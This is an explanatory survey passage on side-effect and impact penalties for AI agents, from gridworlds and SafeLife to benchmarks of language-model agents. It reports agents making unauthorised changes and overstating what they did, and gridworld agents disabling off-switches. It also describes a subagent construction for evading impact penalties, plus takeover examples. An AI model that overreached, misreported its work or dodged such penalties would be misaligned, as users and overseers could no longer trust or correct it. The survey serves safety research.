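Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, define the agent's reward as

$$R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\big(|\Delta_1|+\dots+|\Delta_n|\big),\qquad \Delta_i=Q^*_i(s,a)-Q^*_i(s,\varnothing).$$

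Here $n$ is the number of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ is the weight. $Q^*_i(s,a)$ is the reward the agent could expect for goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible. If one of three auxiliary goals is to put flowers in the vase, breaking the vase might reduce that goal's $Q^*$ from 0.9 to 0 and leave the other two unchanged, for a penalty of $0.3\lambda$.

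The auxiliary goals don't have to matter to anyone. Turner and colleagues reason that an action which greatly changes the agent's ability to achieve many arbitrary goals probably also damages what the designer wants. AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses because it uses the absolute value of the change, whereas relative reachability penalises only losses.

### Results in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested all three distance measures with all three baselines in small gridworlds. They used the sushi, the vase, and the box from DeepMind's 2017 suite. The agent has to push this box out of its way, and the shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner. The table shows the results for relative reachability with $\gamma_r=0.99$. AUP gave the same pattern.

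| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent takes the dish from the diner | Vase stays safe | Box stays movable |
| Inaction from the start | Diner eats | Agent puts the vase back | Box stays movable |
| Inaction at the last step | Diner eats | Vase stays safe | Box stays movable |

The unreachability measure failed in the box world with every baseline. Even a careful push is irreversible there because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Both routes therefore receive the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one.

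Setting $\gamma_r=1$ was the one way to use the inaction baseline without losing the vase. Relative reachability then penalises only permanent losses. An agent with a whole vase can still reach every state available to an agent with a broken one, so rescuing the vase incurs no penalty and the agent has nothing to offset.

Another test let the agent disable an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, penalties that counted only losses didn't prevent the agent from disabling the switch. Penalties that also counted gains did, because an agent that can't be switched off has more options than the baseline allows. Krakovna and colleagues add that counting gains can interfere with changes people want.

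The test conditions favored the penalties. A perfect simulator calculated what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The team also tuned $\beta$ separately for each penalty in each environment, using the hidden score that measured what the designers actually wanted. The results are good evidence of which incentives each penalty design creates, but not of how easily a designer could apply it in an unfamiliar environment.

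### Rewarding the agent for possible future tasks

Two years later the DeepMind team derived a similar measure from an explanation of why side effects matter. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, argue that people mind a broken vase because they may later want something done with it. The agent therefore gets an extra reward for being able to carry out an unknown next task, starting from the state in which it leaves the room:

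$$\beta\,D\,\big(p_1V^*_1(s)+p_2V^*_2(s)+\cdots\big),\qquad V^*_i(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big].$$

Here $s$ is the agent's current state and $\beta$ is again a weight. Future task $i$, which has probability $p_i$, is to reach a particular goal state, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the best policy needs to get there from $s$. The factor $D$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that. With $\gamma=0.99$, a goal state with flowers in the vase contributes a value of about 0.95 if it is five steps away. If the vase is broken, $N_i$ is infinite and the value is 0.

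In this simple form, the reward encourages interference. Future tasks might involve the sushi, so the agent benefits from saving it from the diner. To prevent this, the team added an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing so far, and made the value depend on the slower of the two agents:

$$V^*_i(s,s')=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\big].$$

If the diner would have eaten the sushi by now, the reference agent can never reach a state with sushi in it, so the task of reaching one has value 0 whatever the real agent does. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in any deterministic environment, this removes the incentive to interfere and creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

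The reference agent does nothing from the start, which is a return to the inaction baseline. This avoids a flaw in the stepwise baseline. Suppose a robot has to open the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will blow over a vase if the door stays open. A stepwise penalty counts the broken vase against the robot when it opens the door. One step later, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the robot gains nothing by closing the door behind it. Under the inaction baseline, the default outcome is still an intact vase, so the robot benefits from closing the door.

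This choice brings back the problem on the conveyor belt, which Krakovna and colleagues propose to solve through the task reward. If the agent receives reward for as long as the vase is whole, and not just once for lifting it, it no longer gains by putting the vase back. That seems reasonable to ask of the designer, because saving the vase is the task and not a side effect.

The experiments used sushi, a vase in the agent's path, the box, and two versions of the puzzle game Sokoban in which the agent collects coins and may get boxes stuck. The table gives the average number of interferences per episode for sushi and of side effects for the others. "Reversibility" is a reward for being able to return to the starting state.

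| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, estimated by a network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward stopped working when the task required an irreversible action, such as collecting a coin. The exact future-task reward worked perfectly until the three-box puzzle, where the computer ran out of memory. A small neural network could estimate the reward there, but about a third of the side effects remained, compared with 12 per cent in the vase world.

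Memory is a basic obstacle for all these measures in their exact form. Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, so a world with a billion states would need $10^{18}$ values. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises the separate objection that AUP and the future-task reward protect the agent's own options. A robot that stores every plate on the top shelf can easily get them down again, so it loses almost no options, but its owner may not be able to reach them.

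### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a much harder test built on Conway's Game of Life. Each cell in the game's grid is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. These rules produce stable patterns, oscillating patterns and chaotic growth that can spread far from a small disturbance.

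A SafeLife agent walks through such a grid and can create or remove living cells next to it. Depending on the level, it earns points for building patterns on blue squares or for removing red cells. Green patterns lie in between and don't affect the reward. They are often fragile, and some levels contain "spawners" that produce new yellow cells at random. The side-effect score, which the agent never receives, measures how far the green cells would have to move to get from their final arrangement to the one they would have had without the agent.

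Wainwright and Eckersley first tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. It helped somewhat on levels without spawners. In pattern-building tasks there, a moderate penalty reduced the side-effect score from 0.35 to 0.21, but also reduced the share of the task completed from 48 to 42 per cent. On levels with spawners, the penalty caused large-scale interference. Agents cleared away the new yellow cells to restore the starting state, and tended to destroy the spawners. In one such task, a mild penalty raised the disturbance of yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, where 1 is the maximum.

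### AUP with a single meaningless goal

Turner and colleagues then tested AUP in SafeLife, where levels have billions of states. Nobody could calculate $Q^*$ exactly there or write a sensible list of auxiliary goals, so the team generated one goal automatically:

1. For 100,000 steps, an agent moved at random and the software saved what was on the screen.
2. A network called an autoencoder learned to compress each saved image into a single number and to reconstruct the image from it as well as possible. That number became the auxiliary reward.
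3. For a million steps, a second network learned how much of this reward the agent could obtain after each action.
4. For the remaining 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on the SafeLife task with the AUP penalty, while the weight $\lambda$ rose slowly from 0.001 to 0.1.

Nothing in this procedure refers to green cells. The comparison was with PPO trained on the task reward alone.

| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's |
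|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 11% higher |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks, in a world far larger than the earlier gridworlds, and usually did so without lowering reward. This is the best evidence that a penalty of this type can work outside toy problems. Reward sometimes even rose, which is odd because a penalty can't improve on a policy that is already optimal for the task. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide learning in a useful direction.

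The size of the effect is less certain. The team scored agents on the same levels they had trained on, eight per training set. In a second experiment on the first task in the table, AUP with the same settings caused just over half as many side effects as PPO, rather than 27.8 per cent, and the appendix suggests that results depended on which levels the generator happened to produce. Side effects also tended to rise with the number of training levels. But AUP caused fewer than PPO in every version tried, even when each episode used a new level, so the agents had not simply memorised where the green cells were.

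Agents trained with the simple penalty on changed cells caused fewer side effects than AUP agents in two of the three tasks without spawners, but they earned less reward. In tasks with spawners, they usually earned no reward and wandered about. AUP's advantage is therefore greatest in environments that change on their own, as a real kitchen does.

Nobody has a full explanation of why one arbitrary auxiliary goal was enough. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying a pattern makes most goals harder for the agent to achieve, so measuring almost any one of them will reveal the loss. Yet four or eight auxiliary goals gave worse results than one, even though more goals had helped in small gridworlds. The penalty also worked only within a narrow range of weights, since raising the final weight well above 0.5 made the agent stop moving.

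### New levels and simulated kitchens

In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) trained a separate safety agent solely to avoid side effects, then penalised the working agent when its action probabilities were very different from the safety agent's. They tested the working agents on 100 SafeLife levels not used in training. When the task was to remove cells from changing levels, an agent with an ordinary side-effect penalty caused little damage because it did little of anything, while the SARL agents completed more of the task.

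A safety agent trained on one task also worked for other tasks without further training, for example when the working agent had to build patterns instead of removing them. This fits Ray and colleagues' conjecture that prohibitions transfer between tasks better than rewards do. But the safety agent learned from a step-by-step measure of side effects that SafeLife supplied, which AUP did not have.

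Later papers have adapted these penalties for other purposes. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline and averages the losses across several learned value functions. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts from the outcome a weighted rate of harm, measured relative to a reference action. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies AUP's formula to language-model agents, replacing the auxiliary values with scores from several overseers.

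*Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation* (Ni, Ehsani and colleagues, 2021) tested a side-effect penalty in a setting much closer to the robot's kitchen. A simulated robot with an arm and a depth camera must find an object in a furnished room, pick it up and carry it to a given place. In one of the paper's examples, a well-trained robot moves a pot from the stove to the table and pushes a coffee maker and a toaster off the counter on the way.

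The penalty depends on $d_t$, the total distance of all other objects from their starting places:

$$r'_t=r_t+\lambda\,(d_{t-1}-d_t).$$

Without discounting, these terms add up to $-\lambda d_T$, so only the final positions matter. The robot can push a chair aside and put it back later, and Ni and colleagues saw it learn to return objects this way. The table gives success rates in test rooms with unfamiliar objects, after equal amounts of training.

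| Training | Object delivered | Delivered with nothing else disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82.7% | 35.5% |
| Penalty from the beginning | 18.0% | 10.5% |
| Penalty added in a second stage | 80.1% | 46.5% |

When the penalty applied from the start of training, many robots learned to end the episode early, before they could disturb anything. Letting the robot learn the task first and adding the penalty afterwards worked much better. Turner and colleagues had similarly increased the weight of their penalty gradually. The two-stage method also beat a Lagrangian version of PPO by more than 30 percentage points on deliveries that disturbed nothing, but more than half of all attempts still failed or disturbed something.

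Learning clumsily first and carefully later works well in a simulator, but an agent that kept learning skills in a real home might need a clumsy phase for each one. The penalty also relies on the simulator for the exact position of every object. It uses the starting state as its baseline, which causes little trouble in a room where only the robot moves things. In a home with a toddler, however, the robot would earn reward by taking each toy away from the child and returning it to its starting position.

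## What side-effect penalties would do to a highly capable agent

A robot with a side-effect penalty might keep taking toys back from a toddler, which is a nuisance. A much more capable agent with the same penalty could foresee more of its own effects, change more of the world, and find ways to keep the penalty low that its designers hadn't considered. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) raises objections to each part of such penalties: the baseline, the distance measure and the weight. Some apply to any agent, but others become more serious as the agent becomes more capable.

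### When doing nothing is dangerous

Doing nothing isn't always a safe default, as the example of the car on the winding road showed. Lindner and colleagues make the same point about a car on a motorway. They add that measuring side effects against the state at the start of the task may not help either, because the car is already moving if the agent takes over from a human driver.

The failure depends on how the software simulates the future. According to Lindner and colleagues, AUP handled delayed effects by assuming that the agent takes its next action and then does nothing more. Under that assumption, both simulated futures end in a wreck, so hardly anything the agent does on the road affects the penalty. They suggest assuming instead that the agent continues with its current policy. The simulated agent then arrives safely while the baseline agent crashes. Because AUP penalises gains in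 ability as well as losses, it would penalise the real agent for staying on the road.

A better default, such as pulling over, would solve the problem for cars. Lindner and colleagues say that designing safe defaults from expert knowledge takes a lot of time and isn't always feasible. Simulation should make safe defaults easier to produce, since Oh and colleagues used it to train a fallback policy for their car. But a general agent would need many such defaults, just as it would need many fallbacks for a safety filter.

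### Better prediction and larger penalties

In a chaotic system, a tiny disturbance leads to a completely different future. When the kitchen robot opens a window, the air it moves changes the weather months later. A weak agent can't predict this, so its penalty doesn't include it. Lindner and colleagues argue that an agent with a powerful physics engine would see large effects from almost every action. It would do nothing if the penalty were weighted heavily, and a lower weight would no longer restrain it. They don't recommend making the agent worse at prediction, because it needs to predict harm in order to avoid it.

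This objection is strongest against a penalty that compares two particular futures. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of spring days whatever the robot does. Two simulated futures that begin with slightly different air currents will eventually have unrelated weather, so one will be wet and the other dry on about 42 per cent of days ($2\times0.3\times0.7=0.42$). A penalty that compares the futures day by day would count all of these differences. But the *probability* of rain is the same with or without the open window, so a penalty that compares probabilities would count none. Lindner and colleagues recommend comparing probabilities, an idea from a 2017 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, but in 2021 they knew of no method that did so.

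AUP reduced side effects in SafeLife even though the Game of Life, on which SafeLife is based, is chaotic. This is some evidence against the objection, but AUP may have worked partly because its small, briefly trained network couldn't predict much detail. Nobody seems to have tested whether the penalty still works when the predictions are very good.

Agents can also observe only part of a real environment. In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri point out that measurement errors grow as the software simulates further ahead. They expect these errors to be worst for the future-task reward, which has to simulate its idle reference agent from the beginning. In *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, an online discussion that Alex Turner started, one contributor ranked irrelevant real-world factors as the greatest concern about these penalties.

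### Harmless, toxic and welcome effects

Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant, with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction produces a kilogram of poison per tonne of product and another produces five kilograms of oxygen. The poisonous reaction incurs the smaller penalty. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't help, because the agent either keeps choosing the poison or shuts the plant down. The penalty would also discourage welcome side effects, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost.

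Mass is a crude measure of impact, and AUP should do better. Poisoning a river makes many goals harder to achieve, whereas releasing oxygen changes little. But AUP protects only the agent's own options. A robot doesn't breathe, so a gas leak that kills everyone in the house could leave nearly all its goals within reach. Designers could add auxiliary goals that depend on people's health, but they would then be specifying what people value, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

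Schimpf and Fluri extend the point to large changes that people might want, such as an agent stopping somebody else's dangerous AI. They argue that relative reachability, AUP and the future-task reward can't separate good drastic actions from bad ones. They also describe how such an action could reduce the future-task reward to almost nothing. This reward counts a future task only if the idle reference agent could also complete it. Suppose a burst pipe would have destroyed the kitchen, and the robot repairs it. In the simulation the reference agent did nothing, so its kitchen is in ruins and it can complete almost no tasks there. The reward is then close to zero whatever the real robot does, so the robot has no reason to spare the vase. Schimpf and Fluri offer this as a hypothesis and ran no experiments, but it follows from the formula.

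### Undoing the right things

An agent should sometimes undo its effects, as with the open front door, and sometimes leave them alone, as with the vase on the conveyor belt. Lindner and colleagues propose distinguishing the cases by whether an effect is a means to completing the task or a consequence of completing it. Opening the door is a means of getting to the shop, so the agent should close it again. The vase being intact is a consequence of completing the task, and usually the reason for the task, so the agent should leave it intact. The distinction matters more for a capable agent because it can undo more. A medical agent with the wrong baseline might cure a patient and then let him die because he would have died without treatment.

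Krakovna and colleagues wanted to stop the agent from undoing its work by rewarding it for as long as the good outcome lasts. Lindner and colleagues see three drawbacks. A reward large enough to do this may also outweigh the harm that the work causes. Many tasks have no single moment of completion. And an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off, which seems the most serious drawback for a capable agent.

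Their alternative uses a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what, to let the agent undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. This would work for the vase if someone supplied the graph. They leave open how to extend it to tasks without a distinct goal state.

### Why no weight may work

Suppose the robot's direct route earns 1.0 and breaks a vase, which shifts the world by 0.5 on some measure of distance. The detour earns 0.9 and spares the vase. Clearing the table shifts the world by 0.4 on either route. With a weight of $w$, the three options are worth

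$$\text{direct: }1.0-0.9w,\qquad \text{detour: }0.9-0.4w,\qquad \text{nothing: }0 .$$

The detour beats the direct route when $w$ is above 0.2, and it beats doing nothing when $w$ is below 2.25. Any weight between these values produces the right behaviour.

If the task is instead to renovate the whole kitchen, which shifts the world by 9, and the other numbers stay the same, the direct route is worth $1.0-9.5w$ and the detour $0.9-9w$. The detour still needs a weight above 0.2 to beat the direct route, but it is worse than doing nothing once the weight exceeds 0.1, so no weight makes the robot take the detour. Below about 0.105 the robot breaks the vase, and above that it does nothing.

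More generally, let $r$ be the reward for the careful route, $g$ the extra reward for the careless one, $h$ the shift from the harm and $T$ the shift from the task itself. The careful route is best when

$$\frac{g}{h}<w<\frac{r}{T}.$$

In this example, the range disappears once $T$ reaches 4.5, or nine times the shift from the vase. A general agent's most useful jobs would involve large changes, so the penalty would be least able to prevent small harms in those jobs.

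Even when a good weight exists, finding it can be risky. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that lowering it in fixed steps can take the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. In the table-clearing example, a designer who starts at 5 and goes down in steps of 2.5 gets a robot that does nothing at 2.5 and breaks the vase at 0. Breaking a simulated vase does no harm, but if an agent first shows its full abilities in the real world, its designers can't catch such mistakes in simulation first.

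In the renovation example, a limit on the total shift would work better than a penalty weight. If the shift may never exceed 9.2, the robot has to take the detour. As in constrained RL, a limit on the average shift would be too weak, because the robot could take the direct route on about 97 per cent of jobs and do nothing on the rest. The designer also has to know, to within about 5 per cent, how much change a renovation requires, which is close to knowing in advance which changes are side effects.

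### Penalising gains in power

Side-effect penalties look more promising when the harm is a catastrophe. Turner, who devised AUP, conjectured that badly chosen goals lead to catastrophe mainly because power helps with almost any goal. An agent can achieve nearly any goal more fully if it has more money and computers and no off-switch. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, he said that very few objectives would avoid catastrophe if an agent fully optimised them, and that finding one is probably hard. A penalty on gaining power would avoid that search, because nobody would have to work out what people value.

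Suppose the renovating robot could also take over the owner's bank accounts and the building's machinery. Doing so would earn 5 and shift the world by 90. For any penalty weight between about 0.050 and 0.105, the robot renovates the kitchen, breaks the vase and leaves the bank accounts alone. So a penalty that fails to protect the vase can still prevent a takeover. Turner suggested that it should be enough if catastrophic plans incur, say, ten times the penalty of the most disruptive plan people would want. The designer could then start with a high weight and lower it slowly until the agent became useful. But this also depends on how much the takeover would earn, and in the example no weight works once it earns more than about 9.5 times as much as the renovation.

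In 2020 Turner proposed measuring power by the agent's ability to achieve its *own* goal, in place of the auxiliary goals. With $R$ as the task reward and $\lambda$ as the weight, the penalty for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(0,\;\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s'_a)]-\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s'_\varnothing)]\big)}{V^*_R(s)-Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)} .$$

$V^*_R$ is the most reward the agent could earn from a state onwards, $s'_a$ is the state after the action, and $s'_\varnothing$ is the state after a step of doing nothing. The numerator measures how much the action increases the agent's ability to earn reward later, excluding reward it collects immediately. The denominator is what the agent would lose by pausing for one step, and dividing by it ensures that small gains in power are still penalized. In a small gridworld with an off-switch, the older form of AUP let the agent disable the switch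 at penalty weights up to 1, while the new form let it do so only up to 0.125.

Using the agent's real task as the auxiliary goal closes a loophole. With a separate auxiliary goal, an agent could become far better at its real task while deliberately getting no better at the auxiliary one. When the two are the same, the penalty applies to any improvement at the real task.

### Building a second agent

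Stuart Armstrong found a different way round the penalty. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, he describes a robot that assembles another robot from parts lying nearby. Its penalty is AUP with the stepwise baseline. The trick goes as follows:

1. Before activating the new robot, the first one programs it to stay out of the way for as long as the first one is pursuing the auxiliary goal, and otherwise to do whatever earns the task reward.
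2. AUP measures how well the first robot *could* achieve the auxiliary goal if it tried. If it tried, the new robot wouldn't interfere, so the measured ability stays the same and building the new robot costs nothing.
3. The first robot then stands still forever. Its action is always the same as the baseline action, so the penalty is always zero, whatever the new robot does.

The inaction baseline gives more protection. In Armstrong's gridworld, the short route to the goal passes a red button, and being able to press that button quickly counts as a gain in power, so the first robot has to take a longer route. The new robot can take the short route because the first robot is still at home, no closer to the button. The restriction is therefore weaker for the new robot, which may become more able to press the button but still must not press it.

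Armstrong's general point also applies to a single robot. These penalties measure what the agent could do in future, so an agent can lower its penalty by restricting its own future actions. If the robot could lock its wheels so that it couldn't turn towards the red button, it could drive straight past it without a penalty.

Krakovna replied that the baseline was partly at fault and that longer simulations could catch the trick. If the software simulates what happens after the new robot is switched on, it will detect that the world has changed and penalize the agent for building it. Armstrong gave two answers in *Stuart_Armstrong comments on Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. First, a rule against building a second agent would need a definition of "agent", which he suspects nobody can give. Second, imposing some penalty for the building work isn't enough, because nothing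 afterwards is penalized. If ordinary work incurs a penalty of $p$ per step for $n$ steps, accepting a one-off penalty of $P$ reduces the total whenever $P<np$. An agent that works for years, as Silver and Sutton want, has a very large $n$.

*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* concludes that a second agent gains nothing under the inaction baseline if the measure doesn't refer to the agent's own abilities, though it defeats every measure under the stepwise baseline. One such measure would compare the number of broken vases with the number in a world where the robot never acted. But a designer who uses this combination still has to deal with the inaction baseline's incentive to undo good work.

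Turner's version of the penalty has the same problem. It compares only the first robot's expected reward after finishing the new robot's program on time with its expected reward after pausing for a step, and Armstrong showed that the program can be written to make the two equal. Turner largely accepted this but still expected a repair, because earlier objections to AUP had also looked fatal and had turned out to concern design flaws that could be fixed.

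No trained agent is publicly known to have carried out this trick, and the agents in SafeLife were far from able to. It requires an agent that plans many steps ahead and accounts for how the penalty works, as a highly capable agent probably would. The building work is also much easier in software, where one command starts another program.

### Turner's later view and the argument over vases

Turner was cautious about these penalties even while he was improving them. In 2020 he worried that competing developers would drop a safeguard that made their systems slower or less useful, and that a single developer who set the penalty's weight too low could cause a catastrophe. By the time he finished his doctorate in 2022, he considered AUP pointless for aligning a general AI, though he was still impressed that it worked in SafeLife with one random goal. He also came to reject an assumption behind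 much of the debate, that a trained agent pursues its reward as a goal. He thought that reward shapes the agent's habits during training, and that what the agent ends up wanting has to be worked out separately. If that is right, it weakens both Armstrong's objection and Turner's original case, since both concern an agent that maximises the penalised reward.

In 2024 Turner wrote that he had expected general AI to come from robotics and deep RL, but that it had come from language instead. He found the old examples of robots breaking vases quaint, because a robot built on a language model would know that its owner doesn't want the vase broken. Such a robot might still break things by misjudging its movements. His reasoning is a good reason to worry less about vases in today's systems, but it doesn't apply to an agent trained mainly in simulation, which would be much closer to what he had expected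 in 2018.

Other researchers doubted the whole line of work from early on. When Turner proposed a forerunner of AUP, a fellow alignment researcher objected that methods that stop robots from breaking vases but fail for very intelligent systems could make things worse, because people might install them and think they had been careful enough, and funders might not be able to tell such work from research on the harder problem. He added that this safeguard could lead an AI to prevent change everywhere, and that a safeguard shouldn't make a well-behaved AI dangerous. Turner answered that he had said plainly where the method broke down, and that small solutions could draw people from near-term safety into the harder problem. His critic agreed that research has to be incremental, but still objected to presenting such work as a contribution to short-term safety.

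Part of the disagreement was about what the penalties were for. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* argues that critics may be faulting the penalties for failing to do things they were never meant to do. A contributor to Turner's discussion of reasons for pessimism distinguished between making an AI safe for general use and making it safe enough for work on reducing existential risk, where smaller side effects might be acceptable. A penalty that let an agent break vases but prevented it from taking over would meet only the lower standard.

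The critics were right that the methods did not scale in their existing form, but there is little sign of the complacency they feared. Even a grant-maker who funded Turner's research wrote that he thought it very unlikely to lead to much progress on the core problems. Krakovna ended her slides, *Measuring side effects*, by asking whether, and how well, any of these approaches could work for a general AI, and whether an agent might simply learn from human feedback to avoid side effects.

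### Unwanted changes by today's software agents

As of October 2026, no frontier developer appears to have publicly reported training its agents with a penalty of this kind. Overman and Bayati's method, which applies AUP's formula to language-model agents, is a research proposal. Yet unwanted side effects are now a practical problem, because language-model agents send emails, edit files and change settings for their users. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term "harmful success" for runs in which a coding agent does what the user asked but also deletes unrelated files or weakens access controls. The user may not check for such damage because the task looks finished.

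The newer tests mostly do without a baseline state. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABENCH, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For every task, the designers list the changes that the user has authorised. If $W$ is the set of changes the agent made and $A$ the set of authorised ones, including a few for routine bookkeeping, the side effects are

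$$W\setminus A ,$$

that is, everything in $W$ that isn't in $A$. A program checks this from the record of the agent's actions, without asking a person or another model.

Eleven language models each attempted every task once. They made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of runs, and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The table shows the rates for four kinds of trap.

| Trap | Example | Runs with unauthorised changes |
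|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | Two emails fit the description, and the agent forwards one without asking | 38.8% |
| Overreach | Asked to answer a customer, the agent also comments on an internal ticket | 11.0% |
| Wrong target | The agent answers an older email that looks similar | 7.8% |
| Knock-on effects | Asked to move a meeting, the agent also sends outside partners new invitations | 6.5% |

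The high rate for ambiguous requests depends on a strict rule that counts any change made before asking the user as unauthorised. Still, every model had instructions to ask if a request was ambiguous. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1 per cent of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

A model's success rate didn't predict very well how often it made unauthorised changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 each achieved the goal in about 88 per cent of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5 per cent of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9 per cent. All eleven models are older than the strongest systems of autumn 2026, whose rates may differ.

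Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models, including the recent Claude Fable 5.1, in a simulated world of nine apps. They added everyday hazards to tasks, including misleading requests from other people, failed commands, and messages that mentioned an app the task didn't require. In the last case, they checked whether the agent tried to change anything in that app. They also recorded irreversible effects outside the task. With all the hazards present, the average success rate fell from 69.5 to 31.3 per cent. The share of runs in which the agent overstated what it had done rose from 27.4 to 61.4 per cent, so a user can't rely on the agent's own report to find out about side effects.

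A list of permissions avoids several of Lindner and colleagues' objections. It doesn't require a safe way of doing nothing, and changes in the weather don't affect it. It allows very large changes that the user asked for and forbids small unwanted ones, such as forwarding the wrong email, which would hardly affect AUP's penalty. But it doesn't measure how bad a violation is, and it can't catch harm that results from an authorised change. Somebody also has to write the list. SABENCH used 47 templates for this, but a general agent would need a list for every job it was given.

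Developers could use checks like these as the cost function in constrained RL, at least for tasks inside a simulated office. An agent without a language model's background knowledge would have to learn from that signal alone that permission to cancel one meeting isn't permission to cancel the whole series.

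## Whether safe behaviour learned in simulation holds in new conditions

Safety filters act while an agent is in use, but costs, learned rewards and side-effect penalties act mainly by shaping the policy during training. They protect people after deployment only if the behaviour learned in training carries over to new conditions. An agent that learns from a cost signal which meetings it may cancel must apply this to calendars it has never seen, and a kitchen robot trained in a simulator must behave safely in a real kitchen.

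### Lava that moves by one cell

Leike and colleagues included a small test of whether agents stay safe in new conditions in their gridworld suite. The agent has to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, and the shortest path runs right beside the lava. Two deep reinforcement learning agents, Rainbow and A2C, trained on a single layout for a million steps. The researchers then moved the bridge up or down by one cell and tested them again. A quick crossing of the small grid is worth roughly 40 points, but Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C −78.5. The agents sometimes ran straight at the lava and sometimes bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

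An agent could pass this test by checking where the lava is, or by learning a path that stays well away from it in case it moves. Training gave Rainbow and A2C no incentive to learn either strategy, because the lava never moved. Leike and colleagues point out that training on many layouts would have made the test much easier, since the new layout would have resembled ones the agents had already seen.

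These agents lost their competence as well as their safety. A robot that keeps bumping into a wall can cause accidents, but its owner will soon notice the problem.

### A correct reward and a wrong goal

An agent can also keep its skills in new conditions but use them for the wrong purpose. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using agents trained with correct rewards.

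Langosco and colleagues' main example was CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents handle unfamiliar levels. Agents that practised on enough computer-generated levels learned to play almost perfectly on all of them, but the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

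An agent that runs to the right often touches the coin by accident, so its score alone can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, describes an agent that got the coin in 59 per cent of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent, and the difference could come from avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested more directly whether their agent had learned to seek the coin. They made the coin invisible, and the agent's score hardly changed.

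Langosco and colleagues found other wrong goals in mazes. They trained one agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Because it had trained only with yellow lines, either colour or shape could have been the goal. Another agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with more keys than chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. A general agent might similarly keep accumulating a resource that had always been scarce in its simulator.

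A wrongly learned goal would be hard to find by inspecting the agent's estimates of value. In CoinRun, the value network, which estimated future reward, gave its highest values near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the agent was able to pass through this wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases, away from the place with the highest estimated value, so the policy and the value network had learned different wrong goals.

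Shah and colleagues' most relevant example for a simulation-trained agent is a failure that nobody had designed the training to produce. A DeepMind agent in a three-dimensional world with obstacles had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know at the start. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed this one too and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, although its inputs included the negative rewards it was receiving.

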